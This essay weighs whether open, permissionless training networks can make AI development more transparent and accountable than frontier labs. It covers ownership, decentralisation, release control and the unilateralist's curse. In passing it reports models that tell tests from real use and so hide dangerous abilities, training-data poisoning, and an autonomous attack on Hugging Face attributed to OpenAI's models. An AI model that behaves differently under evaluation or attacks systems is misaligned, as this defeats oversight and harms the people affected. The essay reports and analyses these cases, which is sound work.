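# Can Open, Permissionless Networks Make AI Development More Transparent and Accountable than Frontier Labs?

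## Labs, open models and permissionless networks: the terms of the dispute

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The lab chooses the data, builds the model, does most of the testing, and sells access while keeping its strongest models on computers it controls. Some developers and writers want to build advanced AI on permissionless networks instead, which anyone who meets the published technical rules can join without an operator's approval. They think a model built in public by many people would be easier to inspect and harder for a few people to abuse. Critics expect such networks to have weaker security, to give anyone access to dangerous capabilities, and to leave nobody who can be held responsible or stop the system when it goes wrong.

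Much of this disagreement is real, but some comes from using the same words for different things. "Open", "decentralised" and "accountable" can each describe several arrangements, and a project can be one without being the others.

### How developers make a model, and who decides

A large language model consists mostly of weights, usually billions of numbers that are set through training rather than written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

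The work begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training software then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Engineers repeat this over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant.

Developers then shape the model's behaviour in post-training. They may give it many sample conversations to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining pairs every prediction pass with a correction to the weights, whereas reinforcement learning can involve a thousand passes for each correction, so reinforcement learning is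 easier to spread over computers with slow connections (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

Deployment makes the finished model available to users. A lab normally does this through a website or a programming interface, so people can send requests and get answers without having access to the weights. The lab can then watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. A developer who publishes the weights loses this control, because nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

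In a frontier lab, one company controls all of these stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tightened security and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. Release decisions are also made internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. These details may have changed, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI also does its own risk assessment during development and after release,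 and its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with outside experts as one source among several.

Open networks have so far opened only part of this chain. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, a model of the same name. Anyone with the hardware could take part in the pretraining, but the project team afterwards did the chat fine-tuning, which taught the model how to deal with users, offline.

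### Auditable, permissionless, ownable

Advocates of open networks tend to promise a model that is auditable (outsiders can inspect it), permissionless (anyone can contribute to it) and ownable (contributors hold a share or a vote). These properties are separate, and existing projects combine them in different ways.

How thoroughly outsiders can audit a model depends on what its developer releases. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run, probe or modify it, but the weights alone do not show what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records. Such models are rare, though Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained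 a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

Whether a training run is permissionless depends on who can contribute. In a whitelisted run, many contributors supply computers, but an organiser approves each of them in advance. The two are not always easy to tell apart. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls the training of Pluralis-8B permissionless, and any machine could apply. But entry was controlled by the Authorizer, a service run by the company Pluralis Research. It could check a machine's hardware, connection and software, it chose which part of the model the machine would work on, and it could later exclude the machine by declining to renew its credential. The control over renewals is the stronger reason to question the label, because the operator can use it against any machine it no longer wants. The entry check is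 arguably not approval in any meaningful sense, since it applies technical thresholds automatically.

These networks usually record ownership on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single one can secretly rewrite it. A token is a tradable unit on such a ledger, unrelated to the fragments of text that machine-learning engineers also call tokens. Networks pay contributors in tokens and often attach votes to them. Stake is a deposit of tokens that gives a participant influence and that the participant can forfeit for bad conduct. A validator is a participant that scores other participants' work and so decides who gets paid. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a primer for a training network on the blockchain Bittensor, describes a typical scheme, in which validators continually measure what each machine contributes and the network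 issues tokens in proportion. An earlier version gave the whole reward to the winner, and participants responded by hoarding their models.

Holding a network's tokens does not always give the holder a say in how it is run. Astrid Intelligence's *Subnet 127 update*, a company notice to investors, reports the sale of 200,000 tokens belonging to one of Bittensor's sub-networks, but Astrid kept the owner key and operational control.

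Owning a model is also in tension with auditing it. A share in a model's income has value only if people must pay to use the model, and few will pay for one they can download. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that each participant hold only a slice of the model, so that no participant can obtain the full weights, while the code and data stay public. Alexander Long calls this kind of model a Protocol Model.

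The table below gives one example of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Example | Auditable? | Permissionless? | Ownable by contributors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lab | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Little: outsiders can query it and read what the company publishes | No | No |
| Open-weight release | Meta's Llama 2 70B | Partly: weights, without the training data | No | No |
| Fully open model | Apertus, the Swiss model | Yes: weights, data and code | No | No |
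| Whitelisted run | INTELLECT-1, by the company Prime Intellect | Yes, at least the weights | No | No |
| Permissionless run | Covenant-72B | Yes: final and intermediate weights | Yes, for pretraining | Partly: tokens for work, but anyone may use the model |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis-8B | Partly: code and data, without the full weights | Mostly: the operator runs the entrance | Intended |

Apertus offers outsiders the most to inspect, and it was made without an open network. Helping people find faults is therefore a good reason to publish weights and data, but a university or a company can do that alone. The argument for a network needs another reason, such as who gets to take part or who gets the proceeds. The second of these aims can conflict with openness, as in Pluralis-8B, where the design meant to give contributors something to own must keep the complete model from them.

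(Away from contributors, at any rate. As Avraham and colleagues describe the run, Pluralis operated the first and last parts of the model, did the averaging for the parts in between and stored the checkpoints, so the company seems to have been in a position to assemble the whole.)

### Distributed and decentralised training

"Decentralised" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the word both to a giant company that links its own data centres and to strangers who pool spare machines over the internet. Grouping them makes sense in engineering terms, because both depend on methods that let distant computers work for long stretches without exchanging much data, but they have little in common when it comes to oversight.

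Kryś and colleagues propose separate names. Distributed training runs across several physically distant sites while one central entity coordinates the work. Decentralised training uses computers that a community supplies, and no central entity coordinates it. The motives differ too. A large company spreads its training out because it struggles to get enough electric power in one place, while a community does so because no member could afford the whole run. The paper sorts training runs by the number of parties that contribute computing power and the number of places where the computers stand:

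| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

The scheme is useful but does not quite match the definitions. The grid classifies projects by who supplies the computers, whereas decentralised training is defined by who coordinates them. INTELLECT-1 falls in the decentralised corner even though Lidin and colleagues point out that it admitted only whitelisted participants, which means someone at the centre decided who could join. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. They name two functions that tend to stay centralised: merging everyone's updates on a single server, and having one organisation hand out tasks and monitor the machines.

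A year later this was still true of at least one prominent network. Avraham and colleagues state that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and they describe full decentralisation as a later goal. It is therefore safer to treat decentralisation as a matter of degree and to check which functions of each network still depend on one organisation. For those functions, an outsider could hope to find somebody to question, or somebody able to stop the run.

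### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that outsiders can get accurate information about how developers made a system and how it behaves. Accountability requires more, though people often use the two words as synonyms. The most useful definition here comes from public administration. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

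The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The obligation can be informal, and so can the consequences, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. But Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information on its own terms. Scholars still use the scheme; *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into much the same steps of explanation, debate and consequence.

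On this account, transparency helps accountability but does not amount to it. Covenant-72B is an example. It was pretrained on Bittensor, and Lidin and colleagues used the network's public ledger to count at least 70 participant IDs that contributed to the model. The count is a minimum because an ID can change owners, and an ID does not by itself identify a person or a company. If a researcher later discovered that somebody had slipped a harmful update into the model, she might trace it to an ID but could not make anyone explain it. The holder has no duty to answer her, and no body exists to put the question. The network's validator can reject a poor update and withhold the reward, which is a consequence of a sort, but it relies on a numerical test and nobody has to justify anything. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, did put its name to the model, and a court or a regulator could find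 it.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from participation. Participants influence a decision before it is made, whereas accountability comes afterwards, when someone has to defend what they did. Token-holders who vote on a network's rules participate in its governance. Their participation may well be valuable, but it does not oblige anyone to answer for a model that later does harm.

Frontier labs can have the reverse problem, a working forum that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand information from the company and delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had many other times asked for more data before its final review.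 This meets Bovens's test of accountability, since the committee can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. But the managers answer to a committee of their own organisation, and these details came out only through a lawsuit. Forums outside the company have begun to make demands as well. OpenAI (2026) presented the governance framework it published in May as an account of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

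## The case for open networks

OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, but customers still have to trust the company's account of what went into the model. Advocates of open networks want to remove that need. Their central text is the position paper *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, which Alexander Long, a machine-learning researcher, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. Long (2024) proposes training frontier models on the computers of many strangers and paying them with a share in the resulting model. He expects this to make advanced AI less dangerous overall, but he also warns of one serious new danger, which is that nobody may be able to switch such a model off.

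Most people who argue for open networks at length stand to gain financially from them. Long founded and runs Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B. The company raised $7.6 million in March 2025 (Weiss, 2025), and its investors also received warrants for any tokens Pluralis might issue, according to ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI startup Pluralis raises $7.6 million in funding* (2025). Nous Research, a company that trains and publishes open models, has more money at stake. According to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M*, a $50 million investment in 2025 valued the company's token at $1 billion before it had launched, and by July 2026 the company was close to raising at least $75 million more. Bittensor's published statement of purpose is in effect an advertisement, since people who already hold the network's token gain when others want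 it.

In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski declares no business interest, though he co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building with AI models. These interests are a reason to be cautious about claims that a network will work. They matter less for the complaints about the labs, because people with nothing to sell make them too.

### Why Long does not rely on open-weight releases

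Companies could reduce secrecy by publishing their weights, as Meta did for years with its Llama models, but Long doubts that they will keep doing so. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, and a company that gives it away has no obvious way to earn the money back. He concedes that free weights make sense for a company that has fallen behind, because they attract developers, but he expects the company to start charging once it catches up.

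In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argues that free weights do not make a model open source. He points out that outsiders lack Llama's training data, cannot help build the next version, and could not afford a new training run even if they had everything else. He also thinks AI could become cheap and still end up as a monopoly, because large technology companies already control the products through which most people would reach it. He compares this to kerosene in the United States, which fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over thirty years while Standard Oil gained a complete monopoly.

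Volunteers could not fill the gap. Long considers Folding@home, a project in which people lend spare computing power to medical research, the best that volunteers have managed. It peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS, a measure of calculations per second, with more than two million devices. The chips that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024 came to about 350 exaFLOPS. Long argues that networks can grow much larger if they pay contributors, citing Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. Meta's chips would have drawn 0.24 gigawatts, roughly a seventieth of that.

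Long has to make the Bitcoin comparison in watts because mining does not involve the kind of arithmetic that trains a neural network. The comparison therefore shows only that money can attract a great deal of hardware and electricity, not that strangers could train a model with them. But it explains why he wants a Protocol Model, which could earn money for its contributors, rather than a larger volunteer project.

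The prediction about open weights seemed accurate for a while. In July 2025, when Meta seemed to be turning away from open models, Long remarked in a post reproduced by OKX that this had been very predictable. At the end of that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that the company's most capable systems might be too powerful to release openly. In April 2026 Meta launched a closed model, and the blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026) complained that developers who had built on Llama could now only join a waiting list.

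Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which users can download and alter, though Meta did not release everything that went into it. It also promised the weights for a version of its stronger Muse Spark, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Other companies had kept releasing open models. That spring, Arcee, a start-up with 26 employees, put out a downloadable model with 400 billion weights on a budget of $20 million. Mike Masnick's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (Techdirt, 2026) also mentions capable open models from Google and Chinese developers.

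So companies are releasing more open models than before. Long's explanation of why they release weights has held up better than his forecast. Meta closed its models when it hoped to lead and opened some again when, in Masnick's view, it was badly losing the race. But there may always be some company that is behind and wants attention, so open weights could keep coming even if no single company publishes them for long. Arcee's budget is also far below the sums Long had in mind, which suggests that a useful model, if not a frontier one, can be cheap enough to give away. Long's argument still holds in that outsiders get open models only when it suits a company to release them, and have no say in what goes into them.

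### Premise 1: users of closed models cannot detect planted or accidental faults

Labs treat their data, training recipes and designs as trade secrets. Long argues that customers can tell whether a model is generally useful but have no guarantee about how it will behave in a particular situation. Someone may have planted a harmful behaviour by tampering with the training data, which researchers call poisoning, or the behaviour may have emerged without the developer noticing. People would still adopt the model, because they choose models for their overall accuracy.

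Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay written before the American election of November 2024, makes the point about trust more bluntly. It says that closed developers ask for trust, while open source lets people "inspect and verify". Konwinski gives the recent example of Anthropic, which had adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Researchers objected that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling the people affected, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski is less bothered by the decision than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. "Safety is error correction", he writes, and he credits the progress of medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

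Nous Research also argues that labs cannot keep their secrets. It cites a hack of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the leak of a model made by the French company Mistral, and it calls safety through secrecy "security theatre". These cases are a good reason for labs not to rely on secrecy, but they do not show that publishing is safer, because someone who steals a model's weights has no reason to audit them for the public.

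An open network would improve on this only if its records exposed faults that tests of the finished model miss, and if enough skilled people read them. Nous Research cites Linux as a precedent, saying that the Linux community fixes security holes more than 50% faster than closed competitors. The precedent fits a network's training code much better than the model itself, because programmers can read code line by line but can't read billions of weights that way.

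### Premise 2: a network's recipe, data and changes are public

In the network that Long describes, anyone could learn the model's design, its mix of data, its algorithms and every later change. He concludes that this would eliminate the risk of hidden faults. Bittensor likewise promises to make development visible to everyone, and gives this as a reason to trust the result.

A published dataset is informative only if the contributors really trained on it, and each contributor works on a machine that the others cannot inspect. The network therefore needs some way to check the work. Long wrote in 2024 that no effective method could yet prove that a contributor had done a frontier-scale computation correctly. His fallback was to recompute a sample of the work and destroy the stake of anyone whose results were wrong.

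Singh, Lu and colleagues make an academic version of the case in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, from the MIT Media Lab. They too see that an anonymous contributor can poison the system without having to answer for it, a problem that Covenant-72B's participant IDs illustrate. Even a perfectly honest record would leave some faults undiscovered, because a developer can know every document in the training data and still be surprised by what the model does. Long's claim about an "entire risk category" is too strong, even for a network that publishes everything he wants it to.

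Advocates also disagree about who should have the weights. Nous Research wants researchers to have them so that they can freely test how a model handles dangerous prompts. Under Long's design, no one gets the full set. Long calls this the "single compromise" and says his design gives "far stronger auditability" than releasing the final weights alone. That could be true if auditors could learn more from the training record than from the model, and if outsiders could also query the model as much as they liked. But when studying the model itself, outsiders would be in much the same position as those who study a closed lab's product today.

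### Premise 3: shared ownership spreads power over what people believe

Long imagines schools in which most pupils have an AI tutor. Help with integration by parts is mostly harmless, but pupils will also ask how oligopolies form and whether they are bad. If a few base models power all the tutors, a handful of companies will shape the answers, whereas textbooks, teachers and parents compete with one another. Long has the same worry about countries. Most will never be able to afford their own frontier model, so their citizens will use one that reflects another country's culture and follows rules they had no part in choosing. Nous Research argues that American voters of either party would not want the other party's leader in charge of powerful AI.

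Long proposes letting people own the model in proportion to the computing power they contribute. Contributors would receive transferable credentials that give access to the model. A small country could contribute what computers it has and get a say in the design. Someone with a credible idea but no money could share in the proceeds by persuading others to contribute their machines.

This would spread power only if computing power were already widely spread, and it isn't. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, a critique of Meta's plans, cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's computing power for AI. Long counts it as an advantage that big data centres could join a network. But if everyone joined in proportion to what they own, those four companies would hold more than 70% of the model. To avoid this,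 a network would need to cap large holdings, divide ownership by something other than computing power, or hope that the largest companies stay away. A share would also have to carry a real say over the data and the design, because a right to use the model, or to part of its income, does not change what an AI tutor tells a child about oligopolies.

### Premise 4: joint training removes the motive to race

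Labs take risks with safety because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Long expects that fear to fade once it becomes clear that people can build a larger model together than any company can build alone. For that to happen, the network would have to outgrow the labs, and the labs and any competing networks would then have to join it instead of speeding up.

### Premise 5: changes must pass collective rules

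The standard objection to open-weight models is that anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and pass the result on. Long accepts this objection but thinks his network avoids it, because nobody holds a complete copy of the model to tamper with. Changing the model would require many participants to agree through the network's own procedure.

The weights would have to stay out of reach permanently, since one complete leaked copy would make the model like any other that can be downloaded. Votes would have to be spread widely enough that no small group could push a change through, though Long concedes that participants with more computing power would have more influence. The voters would also need to care about safety. Long observes that people who earn money from a dangerous model will be reluctant to shut it down. The same people would be voting on safeguards that make the model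 less profitable, and there is little reason to expect them to be more public-spirited then.

Singh and colleagues propose that a set of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce guardrails across the network. That might work better than a vote, but it again gives special powers to a few participants, and somebody has to choose those participants. Nous Research might not want the rules at all, since it describes its mission as supporting the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models. An advocate can accept the first three premises and reject this one.

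### How others took up the case in 2026

By the summer of 2026, complaints about concentrated power had spread well beyond projects that issue tokens. Battelle (2026) reports in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had warned against trusting Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the power they were gaining. Microsoft is itself one of the four companies in Goodman's estimate.

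Konwinski makes the most careful case for openness. He accepts that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why others therefore want to restrict access. But he objects that a few private companies then decide who may work at the frontier and what the rest of society may see. He argues that the internet avoided this because Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others made specific decisions that kept its foundations open to anyone. For AI, he proposes a research commons rather than a permissionless network. It would have public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computers and leading scientists from many institutions, though he admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs' budgets. Somebody would have to decide who gets time on those computers, which makes the commons closer to a large public laboratory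 than to Bittensor.

Zuckerberg's contribution reached far more people. He published a short version in the *Wall Street Journal* in July, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised, and expanded it on 10 August into Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone because people's values conflict. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power in which many people and companies have capable AI and keep one another in check. For example, he thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, but that if only one person had one, that person could win without deserving to. He thinks the greatest danger is labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, and he promises that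 Meta will resume some open releases.

This supports Long's diagnosis more than his remedy. Zuckerberg wants to distribute the use of AI, mostly through personal agents that Meta would build and run. Contributors would not own the models, and Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing them. He does not want to end the race either, and warns that delaying American releases by even a month could be risky. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, notes that he was absent when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for pacing AI development that September. Meta also has a large commercial interest. Advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter and pays for Meta's computers, but PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising".

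Masnick had warned against centralised technology for years, often using Meta as his example, and he did not drop the argument when Zuckerberg adopted it. He agrees that open weights matter and that concentrated power is dangerous, but he does not believe Zuckerberg will act on either belief when doing so would hurt his own interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future similarly called Zuckerberg out of touch but right about open-source AI.

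Techdirt cites Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, as evidence. Meta initially promised to connect Threads to ActivityPub, an open standard that lets separate social networks exchange posts. As Threads grew, the company lost interest and put the work into "maintenance mode". Masnick draws a lesson about Meta, but the episode is also relevant to choosing between a company's promise and a public protocol. Meta could not close ActivityPub to everyone else, and advocates of open networks like protocols for this reason. But ActivityPub could not keep Meta involved, and a training network would depend on its largest contributors far more than a social network does.

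Pluralis opens its website with a line from *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, about how the distribution of power decides who can train AI models and who is "merely subjected to them". Religion News Service (2026) reported that Leo wrote in the same letter that power in the hands of a few tends to become opaque and evade public oversight, which is close to Long's first premise. But he also wrote that "responsibility must be clearly defined at every stage", beginning with the people who design and develop the systems, and a network of anonymous contributors would struggle to meet that demand.

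## The case for identifiable developers under public oversight

The main argument against open networks also starts from Pope Leo's demand that somebody be responsible at every stage. Supporters claim that a government can inspect, regulate, sue or stop an identifiable company, but not a network of anonymous participants. They can hold this view without trusting the labs or approving of their secrecy.

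Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, holds roughly this view, though he also opposes concentrated power. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) names three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control over the AI. In April 2026, he argued that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, require urgent international cooperation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). That October, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

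### A known party can restrict access

A lab that keeps its weights private can also control who uses the model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that by default Anthropic can block any user who breaks its terms, whereas anyone can download an open model anonymously. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it.

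Governments can use this control too. In 2026 the US government told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a newsletter on AI safety. Officials knew whom to write to, and the company was able to comply. A similar order about Covenant-72B could go to Covenant AI, which could delete its own copy and nobody else's. With a fully decentralised Protocol Model, officials would find no one who could withdraw it. (Today they could go to Pluralis, but only because its network still depends on the company.)

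This control lasts only as long as the company keeps its weights and models contained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that security may be too weak against sophisticated attackers, though no publicly confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Having a known developer did not prevent the attack, but it gave members of Congress, who demanded urgent action, a company to question.

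### Testing before release

An identifiable developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer can also release a model in stages, to increasingly large groups, and stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach for open weights, in which developers would publish only the models that meet concrete safety criteria.

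A permissionless training run has no obvious point at which to decide whether to release the model. If the network publishes intermediate versions during training, outsiders get each new ability at about the time it appears. The network could keep those versions private until somebody had tested them, but then a person or organisation would have to hold them and have the authority to block their release. That person or organisation would be doing much of what a lab does now.

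Tests have also become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. If the ability is discovered later, the developer of a hosted model can restrict the model.

### Nobody can undo a release of weights

Hosting sites can remove a published model, which deters many casual misusers, but determined people can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay in favour of open models, acknowledges that they may be impossible to withdraw.

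The argument from irreversibility is that a developer unsure whether a model is safe has a reason to delay publishing the weights whenever it expects to learn more, even if publishing looks like the better choice today. Suppose it thinks the model is probably safe. If it waits a year and the model turns out to be harmless, it can still publish the weights, and the world has lost a year of benefits. If it publishes at once and the model turns out to be dangerous, it can't take the weights back.

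This reason matters more the longer the danger would last. A host can withdraw a harmful model once it notices the harm, but a published model can keep doing harm until society has defences against it. Another forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, predicts that openly releasing models that are good enough at helping to make biological weapons would cause many deaths, because measures such as strict screening of DNA orders are not in place. With far better biodefence, the same models would no longer pose this risk.

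Waiting also achieves less if somebody else is about to publish an equivalent model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Withholding weights may therefore delay public access to these capabilities by months rather than years. That could still be enough time for software companies to fix many of the vulnerabilities that a new model finds.

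Supporters of open release often ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists. The question is sensible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small additions can accumulate. Ten developers could each truthfully say that their release made little difference, even if the ten releases together made the world much more dangerous. One country can't solve the problem alone, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

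### Regulators can find large data centres

A frontier lab needs buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Americans notice the data centres near their homes, and protested against them nationwide in July 2026. Regulators could use this visibility to learn who can train a frontier model, and perhaps to check what they are training.

The argument is weaker if strangers can train a comparable model on scattered machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The argument also doesn't help with models that are already public, since some of them run on a personal computer.

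### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general theory behind the fear that a few people will misuse what most people use responsibly. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

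Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to blow up a city, that would be about 8,000 people today, and cities would not survive for long.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no global authority can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks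 it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

He sees little hope in improving people's motives. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a handful could be enough. The remaining options are to control what people can obtain or to watch them closely. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA for customers, so the public wouldn't need to own the machines. A lab that sells access to a model but keeps the weights works in much the same way.

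But Bostrom also considers technologies that powerful actors would be tempted to use, such as weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Restricting these to a few parties doesn't help if those parties have strong reasons to use them. The case of labs cutting corners on safety to beat one another is closer to this than to the case of the homemade bomb.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise about small groups. In his reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that it is getting easier for them to do great damage with germs, hacking or anything else. He also warns against designing policy around extreme and unlikely cases. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the black ball as established, but such a risk might not show up in past data before the first disaster.

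### The unilateralist's curse

People can also cause a disaster while meaning well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members each judge independently whether an action that affects everyone would do good. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done it before him but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

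Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. Each one then holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their judgements are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases the model is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, so each developer errs one time in 20. With three developers, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For fifty developers to be as safe as three, each would have to reduce its error rate from 5% to about 0.3%.

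These results depend heavily on how the developers make the decision:

| How they decide | 3 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently and can release alone | 14% | 92% |
| All rely on the same test, which is wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| Each judges independently, but a majority must agree | 0.7% | Almost 0% |

The formula's most important assumption is that developers make mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes overlap, which lowers the chance of a release. If fifty developers relied on five independent testers, for instance, that chance would be about 23%. But the formula also assumes that all developers are equally careful. A single developer that does no testing, or ignores the results, could make a release nearly certain however careful the others are.

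Developers should also make fewer errors as the danger becomes more obvious. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person sees the true value of an action plus a random error. A 5% chance of misjudging the action corresponds to a harm about 1.6 times the typical size of that error. If the harm were three times the typical error, there would be only about a 7% chance that at least one of fifty developers would release the AI model. The curse is therefore strongest for dangers that are real but easy to miss.

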